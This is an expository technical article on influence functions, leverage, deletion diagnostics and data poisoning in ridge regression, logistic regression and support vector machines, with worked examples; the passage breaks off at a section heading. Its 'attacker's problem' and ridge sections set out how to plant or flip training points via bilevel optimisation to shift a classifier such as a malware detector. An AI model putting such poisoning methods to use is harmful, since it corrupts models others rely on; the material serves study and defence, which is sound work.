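# Influence functions and data poisoning in regularised linear models and support vector machines

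## How a trained linear model is built from its training points

A linear model turns an input into a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. Training picks the weights that best fit a set of examples with known answers. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, which helps keep the model from fitting noise in the examples. Ridge regression, logistic regression and the support vector machine are regularised linear models that differ in how they measure a bad fit.

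Because the weights come from the data, they might differ if one training point were missing or had another label. Statisticians began studying how they would differ in the 1970s, and they use the influence function to answer this without retraining the model. Security researchers study data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to change the trained model. This is a practical concern wherever the data come from outside. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives the example of malware detectors, whose training samples often come from web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attacks).

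Influence functions and data poisoning both rely on the fact that the gradient of the training objective is zero at the trained weights. Rearranging this stationarity condition expresses the weights as a sum over the training points. Differentiating it gives the rate at which the weights move when a point changes.

### The weights as a sum of inputs

Let x be an input, y its label and w the weights, so that the score is w·x. Training on n points minimises

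J(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + Σ loss(w; x_i, y_i)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Papers on support vector machines usually divide everything by λ and put a constant C = 1/λ in front of the losses. Others average the losses over the n points, and a penalty of strength λ′ on averaged losses is the same thing as λ = nλ′ here.

Ridge regression predicts a number and uses the squared loss, ½(y − w·x)². The two classifiers use labels +1 and −1, and their losses depend on the margin y w·x, which is positive when the score has the right sign. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) and gives the label +1 a probability of σ(w·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), which is zero when the margin is at least 1. All three losses are convex, and with the penalty added, J has exactly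 one minimum.

Each loss depends on w only through the score. By the chain rule, then, the gradient of point i's loss is loss'_i x_i, where loss'_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score w·x_i. The gradient of the penalty is λw. Setting the total to zero gives

λw + Σ loss'_i x_i = 0, and so w = −(1/λ) Σ loss'_i x_i.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the same derivation with averaged losses. The coefficient of a training point x_i is the number that multiplies it, −loss'_i/λ. Calculating the coefficients from this formula requires training the model first, because loss'_i depends on the trained weights.

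| Model | Loss of point i | Coefficient of x_i |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | ½(y_i − w·x_i)² | (y_i − w·x_i)/λ |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i)) | y_i σ(−y_i w·x_i)/λ |
| Support vector machine | max(0, 1 − y_i w·x_i) | α_i y_i, with α_i between 0 and C |

For ridge regression, the coefficient is the residual (the true value minus the prediction) divided by λ. Residuals have no upper limit, so the coefficient has none either. Hammoudeh and Lowd recall the classical result that a single outlier can shift the weights arbitrarily far in least squares without a penalty. This remains true with a fixed penalty, because the ridge weights are linear in the labels and a sufficiently extreme label can still move them arbitrarily far.

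The logistic coefficient is y_i times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, divided by λ. Its size is always below 1/λ, whatever the label. It is also never zero, so every point contributes to the sum, though the contribution is negligible where the model is confident and right. The cap on the coefficient protects less than it seems to, because each term in the sum is the coefficient times the input, and a very long input can produce a very large term.

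### The kink in the hinge loss

The hinge loss has slope −y when the margin is below 1 and slope 0 when it is above. At exactly 1 it has a kink and no derivative. A convex function at a kink has a range of subgradients instead, the slopes of all the lines that touch the graph there and nowhere rise above it. For the hinge loss these are the numbers −g y with g anywhere from 0 to 1, and the stationarity condition asks only that some choice of g makes the total zero. With α_i = g_i/λ the weights become w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, and the points fall into the classes that Biggio and colleagues use:

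- Reserve points have a margin above 1 and α_i = 0. They are absent from the sum.
- Error points have a margin below 1 and α_i = C. The name is a little unfair, since a point with a margin of 0.5 is on the correct side.
- Margin points have a margin of exactly 1, and α_i normally lies strictly between 0 and C.

A margin point's α_i depends on the rest of the training data and can't be determined from its own loss alone. For example, a model with one feature and λ = 1 (so C = 1) is trained on three points: x = 3 with label +1, x = −1 with label −1, and x = 0.5 with label +1. The minimum is at w = 1, where the margins are 3, 1 and 0.5. The point at 3 is a reserve point with α = 0, and the point at 0.5 is an error point with α = 1, which contributes 0.5 to the weight. The remaining 0.5 must come from the margin point at −1, so its α is 0.5.

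Most textbooks instead derive these rules by writing training as a constrained optimisation problem and using the KKT conditions (stationarity, plus rules on which constraints hold with equality) to characterise its solution. The α_i then appear as multipliers on the constraints.

### The representer theorem

The representer theorem uses geometry, not derivatives, to show that the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any candidate w can be split into a part u that is a weighted sum of the training inputs and a part v perpendicular to all of them. Since v·x_i = 0 for every training point, v has no effect on the training scores or, therefore, on the losses, but a nonzero v makes w longer. Removing it leaves the fit unchanged and reduces the penalty, so v must be zero at the minimum. The argument works for any loss, convex or not, provided a minimum exists. It does not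 give the coefficients of the weighted sum, and finding those requires the stationarity condition.

It follows that a prediction needs the inputs only through inner products: the score of a new input x is Σ c_i x_i·x, with c_i the coefficients. One can then replace x_i·x by a kernel K(x_i, x), a function that acts as an inner product between transformed versions of the inputs, and get

f(x) = Σ c_i K(x_i, x).

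A common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−(γ/2)‖x_i − x‖²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The model is still linear in the transformed space, but its boundary can be curved in the original one. Training now finds n coefficients regardless of the number of dimensions in the transformed space, which may be infinite.

Dinuzzo and Schölkopf (2012), in *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces*, show that the representer theorem holds for any penalty that is a non-decreasing function of the norm ‖w‖. For wide families of problems, including those with the hinge loss, it holds only for such penalties. They assume the penalty is lower semicontinuous, a mild condition that allows corners and some jumps.

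The L1 penalty, λ Σ |w_j|, which practitioners use to force many weights to exactly zero, can produce a w that is not a weighted sum of the training inputs. For example, take a single training point x = (1, 0.5) with y = 1, the squared loss and λ below 1. The penalty is the same for a given weight on either feature, but the first feature raises the score more per unit of weight, so the solution is w = (1 − λ, 0), which is not a multiple of x. The stationarity condition still holds, but its penalty term is now λ times a subgradient of Σ |w_j|. This subgradient gives the sign of each non-zero weight but not its size, so the sum of inputs no longer gives w. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) recovers a kernel sum for L1 and similar penalties, but, as Hammoudeh and Lowd explain, this requires a special kernel built from the penalty's subgradients.

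Many models add an intercept b to the score, giving w·x + b, and leave it out of the penalty. Setting the derivative of J with respect to b to zero gives Σ loss'_i = 0, so the coefficients must sum to zero. This means that the residuals sum to zero in ridge regression, and that Σ α_i y_i = 0 in the support vector machine, where the two classes therefore have equal total weight. Planting a point with a positive α therefore changes at least one other coefficient.

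### Terms, deletion effects and influence

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents an explanation method that treats point i's term in the sum as, roughly, the amount that point i is responsible for. The method applies the sum to the last layer of a neural network, which is a linear model on the features that the earlier layers compute. It calls training points excitatory or inhibitory according to the sign of their contribution to a prediction.

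The decomposition describes exactly how a given model arrives at a score, but it can be badly wrong about what would have happened without a point. In the earlier one-feature support vector machine, the error point at 0.5 contributes half of the weight. Deleting it leaves the minimum at w = 1, because the margin point's α rises from ½ to 1 and replaces the lost term completely. The deletion effect, which is the actual change from removing a point and retraining, is therefore zero. Deleting the margin point instead, whose term is also 0.5, lowers the weight to 0.5.

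For convex losses, deleting a point never moves w further than the length of that point's term. At the old weights, the gradient of the remaining objective has length |loss'_i| ‖x_i‖, and that objective curves upward at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so the new minimum is at most |loss'_i| ‖x_i‖/λ away, which is the length of the term. A single prediction, however, can change by more than the point's term in it. If x_i is perpendicular to a test input, its term in that prediction is zero, yet deleting it may still change the prediction because the other coefficients readjust.

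Measuring every deletion effect means training n + 1 models. The influence function replaces the retraining by a derivative. Put a small extra weight ε on point i's loss, and call the resulting minimum w(ε). Its stationarity condition is

λw(ε) + Σ_j ∇loss_j(w(ε)) + ε ∇loss_i(w(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first two parts give the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, times the rate at which the weights move. The last part gives ∇loss_i(w), since the term that still carries a factor ε vanishes. So

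dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇loss_i(w), with H = λI + Σ_j loss''_j x_j x_jᵀ.

This is the influence function of point i. Deleting the point takes ε from 0 to −1, and if the rate stayed constant along the way the weights would change by

w₋ᵢ − w ≈ H⁻¹ ∇loss_i(w) = loss'_i H⁻¹ x_i.

This differs from the point's term, −loss'_i x_i/λ, in that the sign is reversed, because deletion removes the point's contribution, and H replaces λ. While λ reflects only the penalty, H also includes the curvature of the losses on the training points, including point i, which limits how far the weights move in directions where the inputs vary a lot. If point i lies in a direction that the rest of the data barely covers, little besides the penalty limits movement in that direction once the point is deleted, so the actual effect of deletion is close in size to the point's full term. The influence estimate can still be far smaller,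 because H includes the curvature of the point's own loss, which for the squared loss grows with the square of the input's length.

For example, a ridge regression with λ = 1 might have two training points, both at x = 1, with labels 3 and 0. The trained weight is 1, the residuals are 2 and −1, and the Hessian H is 3. The first point's term is 2, and the influence estimate of deleting the point is −2/3. Retraining without it gives a weight of 0, so the actual effect of the deletion is −1. The estimate is too small in magnitude because it uses the Hessian of the full data, which is 3, but the Hessian after the deletion is 2. For the squared loss, correcting for the point's leverage removes this error exactly. Leverage is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point determines the fit at its own location.

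These errors can accumulate when many points are removed at once. In the example, the two estimates sum to −1/3, but deleting both points changes the weight by −1. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that, at scale, summed influence estimates also tend to understate the effect of removing a coherent group, although they rank groups well.

The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian H. In linear models, the penalty makes H invertible because H is never smaller than λI. The hinge loss needs separate treatment because it is not differentiable at its kink and its second derivative is zero everywhere else.

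The idea predates its use in machine learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace it to Hampel's work in robust statistics (1974) and to a 1972 memorandum by Jaeckel, who called his version the infinitesimal jackknife. Cook proposed deletion diagnostics for linear regression in 1977, and later authors usually take the formula from his 1982 book with Weisberg. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, also credit Beckman and Trussell (1974) and Pregibon (1981) with deriving deletion effects from the optimality condition, without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to modern models. Forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for p weights, which is impractical for a large neural network, and much of Koh and Liang's contribution was a way to avoid it.

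Yeh and colleagues compared their coefficients with influence functions. On an image network, they found training images that made large contributions to a test image's score but had zero influence, and others with large influence and small contributions. On a toy problem with a wide gap between the classes, every training point had exactly zero influence on the chosen test point, while the contributions still picked out points near the boundary. They present this as an advantage of their method. But part of the disagreement arises because they measured influence on the test point's loss, which is flat when the model is confident, and contributions to its score. Zero influence can also be a correct estimate of what deleting a training point would do. In their table of methods, Hammoudeh and Lowd mark influence functions, but not the coefficient method, as an estimate of the deletion effect.

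The coefficients can still help find wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate cars from horses after flipping 40 per cent of the training labels, which reduced test accuracy to 0.55. They then simulated a person checking and correcting the labels in a given order. Checking in order of coefficient size found as many wrong labels as checking in order of influence. In logistic regression, the size of a point's coefficient increases with its training loss, so the person was checking the worst-fitted points first.

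### The attacker's problem

An attacker can add points to the training set, alter the inputs of existing points, or change their labels. Adding points is the easiest. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) argues that anyone can add points to data scraped from the public internet, whereas altering stored data requires a break-in. Altering makes more sense when the "attacker" owns the data and wants to spoil them for anyone who trains on them without permission. Changing only the labels is called label flipping, which *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) treats as a separate category.

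The influence formula covers all of these. Adding a point means ε = +1 on a loss that was not there before, so the estimated change is −H⁻¹ times the new point's loss gradient. Replacing one point by another is a deletion plus an addition:

change in w ≈ −H⁻¹ (∇loss_new − ∇loss_old).

For a flipped label in logistic regression, the bracket equals y_i x_i because the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence about the point. Flipping a point that the model classified with near certainty, and that contributed almost nothing to the weights, therefore moves them as much as flipping an uncertain point with the same input. The hinge loss behaves similarly. Flipping a reserve point's label raises its α, at the old weights, from 0 to the maximum C.

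Attackers also differ in their aims. *Wild Patterns* (2017) distinguishes error-generic attacks, meant to cause as many mistakes as possible of any kind, from error-specific attacks, meant to cause particular mistakes. In the narrowest case, the attacker wants to change a single prediction, such as getting one piece of malware classified as harmless, and would rather leave overall accuracy unchanged so that nobody notices.

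In the white-box setting, as *De-Pois* (2021) describes it, the attacker knows the clean training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) places a grey-box attacker between the two, for instance one who has part of the training data. These categories are not strict. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), transfer attacks, which are prepared against a stand-in model, usually count as black-box even though they assume some knowledge of the data or the model, and some attacks also depend on knowing the test points. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker has the exact training set, which they admit is generally unrealistic. They defend this as a worst-case analysis and note that a real attacker could use a substitute sample from the same source.

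Put together, these choices define an optimisation with another optimisation inside it, a bilevel problem. Let D be the clean training data, D_c the attacker's points and V a set of untouched validation points. For an attack on overall accuracy the attacker solves

maximise over D_c: A(w*) = Σ over V of loss(w*; x_k, y_k)
subject to: w* minimises J on D together with D_c,

with D_c restricted to whatever number and kind of points the attacker can plant. To go after one prediction, replace the sum by a measure of how strongly the model favours the wrong answer there. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) states the problem in this form for linear classifiers and a single poisoning point.

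Taken literally, the constraint demands a full training run for every candidate D_c. The usual way round this, which *Wild Patterns* calls a common trick, is to replace the inner problem by its equilibrium conditions. For a convex J nothing is lost, because the stationarity condition holds at the minimum and nowhere else. The attacker can then differentiate it with respect to the planted input x_c, just as the statistician differentiates it with respect to ε, and for a smooth loss the result is

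dA/dx_c = −∇A(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂(∇loss(w*; x_c, y_c))/∂x_c,

where H is now the Hessian on the poisoned data. This derivative is exact, and the attacker can climb along it in small steps, retraining as the point moves. The weak spot is the shape of the hill. A is not a convex or concave function of x_c even when J is convex in w, so the climb may end on a local peak. The harm that such an attack achieves is a lower limit on what an attacker with the same budget could do, and a defender needs an upper one.

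## Ridge regression: the exact effect of deleting or changing one point

With the squared loss, the stationarity condition is a set of linear equations, so the trained weights have a closed-form solution. The effect of deleting a point also has a closed form, so we can compute it for every point after training once.

Let the training inputs be the rows of a matrix X and the labels the entries of a vector y. The stationarity condition reads

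Hw = Xᵀy, with H = XᵀX + λI,

so w = H⁻¹Xᵀy. The Hessian H depends on the inputs and the penalty, and no label appears in it. Write r_i = y_i − w·x_i for the residual of point i, and

h_i = x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i

for its leverage.

### The deletion formula

Deleting point i subtracts x_i x_iᵀ from H and x_i y_i from Xᵀy. The subtracted matrix has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. For such a change the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

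(H − x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹x_i x_iᵀH⁻¹/(1 − h_i).

To get the new weights, multiply this by Xᵀy − x_i y_i. The first part gives w − H⁻¹x_i y_i. In the second part, x_iᵀH⁻¹(Xᵀy − x_i y_i) equals w·x_i − h_i y_i, so that part gives H⁻¹x_i (w·x_i − h_i y_i)/(1 − h_i). Adding the two and simplifying leaves

w₋ᵢ − w = −H⁻¹x_i r_i/(1 − h_i).

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) goes through the same steps for least squares without a penalty. With λ > 0, h_i is always below 1, so the division by 1 − h_i is never a division by zero. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows this by writing h_i = q/(1 + q), where q = x_iᵀ(H − x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹x_i is computed from the remaining data and is finite and never negative.

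The influence function estimates this change as −H⁻¹x_i r_i, which omits the factor 1/(1 − h_i). The omission makes little difference for a point with leverage 0.01, but at leverage 0.9 the estimate is only a tenth of the true effect.

For example, take one feature, no intercept, λ = 1 and the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 9). The first two lie on the line y = x and the third is far above it. Then H = 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15 and Xᵀy = 1 + 4 + 27 = 32, so w = 32/15 ≈ 2.13. The model predicts 6.4 at x = 3, so the residual there is 2.6.

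The third point's term in the sum of inputs is 2.6 × 3 = 7.8. This is more than three times the weight, because the other two points' terms are negative and add up to −5.67. The influence function estimates that deleting the third point lowers the weight by 3 × 2.6/15 = 0.52. The point's leverage is 9/15 = 0.6, so the exact fall is 0.52/(1 − 0.6) = 1.30. Retraining on the first two points confirms this, giving H = 6, Xᵀy = 5 and w = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

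For ridge regression, using the Hessian of the remaining data (6 instead of 15) in the influence formula is equivalent to including the factor 1/(1 − h_i). *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) makes the same substitution for other losses, where it is only approximate.

### Why the influence function falls short

Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, trace what happens between full training and deletion. Let ω = 1 + ε be the total weight on point i's loss, which deletion lowers from 1 to 0. With H, r_i and h_i still taken from the full fit, the model moves at the rate

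dw/dω = H⁻¹x_i r_i/(1 − (1 − ω)h_i)².

In the example, the rate rises from 0.52 at ω = 1, the value the influence estimate uses, to 3.25 at ω = 0, as the curvature of the point's own loss disappears. The average rate over the path is 1.30. Welsch and Kuh recommend deletion as a diagnostic partly because it is a compromise between the rates at the two ends.

They work with ordinary least squares, but they also show that ridge regression is least squares on a slightly larger data set. The larger set has one extra artificial row for each feature, with √λ in that feature, zeros elsewhere and label 0. In the example, the penalty acts like a fourth point at (1, 0). Results for least squares therefore also hold for ridge regression, with the artificial rows counted as data.

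The missing factor can also put the points in the wrong order. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that in least squares there are labels for which the influence function picks the wrong point as the most influential. For example, suppose the inputs are still 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, but the labels are now 3, 0 and 4, so that w = 1. The influence function estimates that deleting the second point raises the weight by 0.27 and deleting the third lowers it by 0.20. The actual changes are a rise of 0.36 and a fall of 0.50. Hu and colleagues argue that a high correlation between estimates and true effects across a data set is therefore of little use to someone looking for the extreme points. For single deletions in ridge regression, correcting the estimates takes little extra computation, since the leverages come from the same H⁻¹. Deleting a group requires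 more than this correction, because its members also change each other's effects.

Two conventions can make the formula inexact. The first is to average the loss over n points and hold the penalty λ′ fixed, so that deleting a point lowers λ from nλ′ to (n − 1)λ′. In the example, λ would fall to 2/3 and the weight would be 0.88, whereas the formula predicts 0.83. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence* corrects for this by refitting the full data with the smaller penalty before applying the formula. The second is to leave the intercept unpenalised. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) warns that the simple formula does not apply in this case. One has to centre the inputs and add 1/n to each leverage, which accounts for the point's effect on the intercept.

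### What leverage measures

The prediction at x_i is Σ_j (x_iᵀH⁻¹x_j) y_j, so the leverage h_i is the number that multiplies the point's own label. In the example, raising the third label by 1 raises the prediction at x = 3 by 0.6. When the leverage is near 1, changing a point's label changes the prediction there by almost the same amount. In least squares without a penalty, the leverage can reach 1. Welsch and Kuh explain that the model then passes exactly through the point, and the other data alone can't determine all the weights.

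Leverage depends on how unusual the input is. For least squares with an intercept, *Linear Model and Extensions* gives it as 1/n plus a multiple of the squared distance between x_i and the average input, measured relative to how much the data spread in each direction. An input can have an unusual combination of feature values even when each value looks ordinary, so plots of one or two features at a time may miss it. In unpenalised least squares, the leverages add up to the number of weights p, so their average is p/n. Welsch and Kuh suggest looking at any point with leverage above 2p/n.

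A point can have high leverage without being an error. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) considers designs with 100 observations and 10 features plus an intercept, where every point would have a leverage of 0.11 if leverage were spread evenly. Skewed features raised the largest leverage to 0.68. At that value, the influence function gives less than a third of the actual effect of deleting the point.

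Tipton's interest is in prediction for new cases, which depends on the same quantities. If x_i·w₋ᵢ is the prediction for point i by the model trained without it, then

y_i − x_i·w₋ᵢ = r_i/(1 − h_i).

The right-hand side is the point's residual under the model fitted without it. For the third point, this is 2.6/0.4 = 6.5, which matches the difference between its label, 9, and the two-point model's prediction, 2.5.

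### Residuals, leverage and influence

A point changes the fitted model only if it has both a nonzero residual and nonzero leverage. In the table, the first two points are fixed at (1, 1) and (2, 2), λ is fixed at 1, and the third point varies.

| Third point | Residual | Leverage | Influence estimate of deletion | Actual change in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 9) | 2.6 | 0.60 | −0.52 | −1.30 |
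| (3, 2.5) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 9) | 8.9 | 0.002 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| (30, 0) | −0.17 | 0.993 | +0.005 | +0.83 |

The point (3, 2.5) has high leverage but no influence, because its label is exactly what the other two points predict. The point (0.1, 9) has by far the largest residual, but its input is so close to zero that the slope hardly affects its fit. The point (30, 0), in the last row, lowers the weight from 0.83 to 0.006, which makes its own residual the smallest of the three. Anyone who checked the worst-fitted points first would inspect the two clean points before it. The influence function doesn't help either, since it understates the effect by a factor of about 150.

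Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a single number that combines residual and leverage. Cook's distance takes the change in all the fitted values when point i is deleted, squares and adds it up, and divides by p s², where s² is the estimated variance of the noise:

D_i = ‖X(w₋ᵢ − w)‖²/(p s²).

Substituting the deletion formula with λ = 0 gives

D_i = (t_i²/p) × h_i/(1 − h_i), with t_i = r_i/(s√(1 − h_i)).

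Here t_i is the studentised residual, the residual divided by its own standard error. The division is needed because a high-leverage point pulls the fit towards itself and so tends to have a small raw residual. Ridge regression gives the same expression if we measure the change in the weights with H in place of XᵀX.

Cook gives four hypothetical points that have the same distance because those with smaller residuals have higher leverage. Their studentised residuals are 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20, and their leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In a model with three weights and 27 observations, deleting any one of them would move the estimate to the edge of its 95 per cent confidence region. Only the last two would count as outliers by their labels.

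He then applied the measure to a well-known data set that relates American employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. Converting his variance ratios to leverages gives the following for four of the years.

| Year | Studentised residual (size) | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1962 | 1.21 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 1956 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 1954 | 0.06 | 0.50 | below 0.01 |

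1956 has the largest residual and 1962 the highest leverage, but 1951 has the most influence. Cook notes that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and a large distance only means that the conclusions depend on the point.

Welsch and Kuh's DFFITS, short for "difference in fits", looks at the prediction at the deleted point itself. By the deletion formula, that prediction changes by h_i r_i/(1 − h_i), which is 3.9 for the third point of the example (from 6.4 to 2.5). Dividing by the standard error of the prediction gives

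DFFITS_i = √(h_i/(1 − h_i)) × r_i/(s₍ᵢ₎√(1 − h_i)),

where s₍ᵢ₎ is the noise estimate from the data without point i. Apart from this last detail, the square of DFFITS is p times Cook's distance. The detail matters when the point is a gross outlier, since such a point inflates s and thereby lowers its own Cook's distance. Hellton, Lingjærde and De Bin (2019), in *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter*, credit Walker and Birch (1988) with adapting DFFITS to ridge regression.

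### Changing a label

Because H does not depend on the labels, w = H⁻¹Xᵀy is linear in them. Changing y_i by Δ changes the weights by exactly H⁻¹x_i Δ and the prediction at any input x by xᵀH⁻¹x_i Δ. The effects of several label changes add up. In the example, correcting the third label from 9 to 3 changes the weight by −6 × 3/15 = −1.2, so the new weight, 0.93, can be calculated without retraining.

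The influence function gives this answer too. Changing a label does not affect the curvature of the objective, so the weights move at a constant rate as the label changes. For the squared loss, influence estimates are therefore exact for label changes of any size and number, and are wrong only when an input is added, removed or changed.

Deleting point i has the same effect on the weights as changing its label y_i to x_i·w₋ᵢ, the prediction of the model trained without it. With that label, the point adds no error at w₋ᵢ, which already minimises the objective on the other points, so w₋ᵢ also minimises the objective on the relabelled data. In the example, changing the third label from 9 to 2.5 lowers the weight by 6.5 × 3/15 = 1.30, exactly as deletion does. *Ridge Regularization* attributes a derivation of this kind to Golub and colleagues and prefers it to the matrix algebra.

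An attacker who plants a point has control over its input as well as its label. Let w and H belong to the model before the attack and let e = y_c − w·x_c be that model's error on the planted point. The same rank-one update, with a plus sign, gives

change in w = H⁻¹x_c e/(1 + x_cᵀH⁻¹x_c).

For a fixed non-zero input, this change grows in proportion to the error, without limit. With λ = 1, adding a planted point at x = 3 with label 9 to the two honest points gives a weight of 2.13. A label of 90 gives 18.3, and a label of 900 gives 180.

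With a larger penalty, the attacker can still produce the same weight but needs a larger label. With λ = 100, the label 900 yields a weight of 24, and a label of about 6,850 is needed to bring the weight back to 180. Whatever input the attacker chooses, the weight vector changes by at most |e|/(2√λ) in length. With one feature, this follows because x/(H + x²) peaks at x = √H, where it equals 1/(2√H), and H is at least λ. Halving the bound requires four times the penalty.

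Rejecting labels outside a plausible range is a more direct defence. Trimmed fitting, which leaves the worst-fitted points out of the loss, is another, but neither would remove the point (30, 0).

### What a larger penalty costs

Raising λ lowers every leverage because it enlarges H. It also shrinks the weights towards zero, even when the data are clean. The table uses the inputs 1, 2 and 3 again. Its last column shows the weight the model would learn if the third label were 3, which would put all three points on the line y = x.

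| λ | Leverage of third point | Weight with label 9 | Fall on deletion | Weight with label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.29 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.13 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

At λ = 10, the third point's leverage and the slope learned from clean data are both about two fifths below their unpenalised values. The deletion effect falls more slowly, and even rises slightly between λ = 0 and λ = 1, because the penalty shrinks the two-point fit more than the three-point fit. Its share of the weight rises throughout, from 56 per cent without a penalty to 83 per cent at λ = 100. A heavy penalty therefore reduces the bad point's absolute effect, but that point still accounts for most of the small weight that remains.

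The results above hold λ fixed, but people choose λ from the data, often by leave-one-out cross-validation, which minimises the sum of the squared held-out errors r_i/(1 − h_i). Hellton and colleagues studied how the chosen λ changes when one point gets more or less weight in that sum. They call a point an expander if giving it more weight lowers λ, and a shrinker if giving it more weight raises λ.

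The third point in the example is an expander. Its held-out error grows from 6 at λ = 0 to 8 at λ = 10, while the errors on the other two points shrink. Its error dominates the sum, so cross-validation chooses λ = 0, which means no penalty. If the third point is kept in training but left out of the sum, cross-validation chooses λ = 18, where the weight is exactly 1. An outlier can therefore remove the penalty that would have limited its effect on the fit. The deletion formula omits this part of the outlier's effect because it holds λ fixed.

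## Logistic regression: influence estimates compared with retraining

For ridge regression, dividing the influence estimate by 1 minus the leverage gives the exact effect of deleting a point. Logistic regression has no such exact formula, because the curvature of its loss, H, depends on the weights. Deleting a point changes H directly, and changes it again by shifting the weights. Finding the true effect requires retraining, so researchers check influence estimates against retrained models. The estimates are close when the training points far outnumber the features and only one point is deleted. With more features, or when whole groups of points are deleted, the estimates are usually too small.

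### The influence of a training point on a test loss

Let q_i = σ(−y_i w·x_i) be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label of point i. The gradient of the point's loss is −y_i q_i x_i, and its second derivative with respect to the score is q_i(1 − q_i), so

H = λI + Σ q_j(1 − q_j) x_j x_jᵀ.

The influence estimate of the change in the weights when point i is deleted is H⁻¹∇loss_i. Multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on a test point (x_t, y_t) gives the estimated change in that loss:

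change in test loss ≈ ∇loss_tᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss_i = y_t y_i × q_t q_i × x_tᵀH⁻¹x_i.

A positive value means that deleting the training point raises the test loss. The factor q_i is large for training points that the model fits badly, which gives mislabelled and ambiguous points more influence. The factor q_t is the same for every training point, so it does not affect their ranking, but it makes all the influences tiny when the model gives the test point's correct label a high probability.

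The last factor measures the similarity of the two inputs. It differs from the inner product x_t·x_i because H⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the training data vary a lot, where the other points resist a change in the weights. Two emails that share a rare word therefore count as more similar than two that share a common one. Koh and Liang point out that a search for the nearest training points leaves out both this resistance and the training error.

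A training point with the opposite label can also help. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell dogs from fish, using features from a fixed image network and 900 training images of each animal. For one test image of a fish, the fifth most helpful training image showed a dog whose features were very different from those of the fish. Because the labels differ, y_t y_i is −1 in the formula, and multiplying it by a negative similarity gives a positive product.

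A small example has one feature, λ = 1 and the points (1, +1), (2, +1) and (3, −1), the last of which looks mislabelled. The minimum is at w = 0, where the model gives every label a probability of ½ and the points' contributions to the negative gradient, 0.5, 1 and −1.5, cancel. The Hessian is 1 + (1 + 4 + 9)/4 = 4.5. The estimated effect of deleting the third point is to raise the weight by 1.5/4.5 = 0.33 and lower the loss on a test point (1, +1) by 0.17. Retraining on the other two points gives a weight of 0.71 and lowers the test loss by 0.29, so the influence estimates have the right sign but are only about half the size of the actual changes.

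### Computing it without forming H

Inverting H takes a lot of computation when the number of weights p is large, but the influence formula requires only the vector s = H⁻¹∇loss_t. We can find s by solving one linear system, Hs = ∇loss_t, for each test point. The influence of each training point on that test loss is then a single inner product, s·∇loss_i.

The method of conjugate gradients treats this as a minimisation of ½sᵀHs − s·∇loss_t and improves a trial s step by step. Each step uses H only through the product Hs, which for logistic regression is

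Hs = λs + Σ q_j(1 − q_j)(x_j·s) x_j.

Computing the product Hs takes about np operations, for one inner product per training point and a weighted sum of the inputs, and doesn't require storing H. For other models, automatic differentiation computes Hs as the rate at which the gradient changes in the direction s. An exact solution takes p steps, but Koh and Liang report that fewer steps usually give a good approximation.

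Even so, every step goes through the whole training set. Koh and Liang also used a stochastic method by Agarwal and colleagues, which starts at s = ∇loss_t and repeats the update

s ← ∇loss_t + s − Ĥs,

where Ĥ is an estimate of H from one randomly drawn training point. If Ĥ were equal to H, the update would stop changing s exactly when Hs = ∇loss_t. The series behind the method is certain to converge if no eigenvalue of H is above 1, so they scale the loss down first where necessary. They average several runs to reduce the noise, and found the method significantly faster than conjugate gradients.

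### Single deletions, in linear models and in networks

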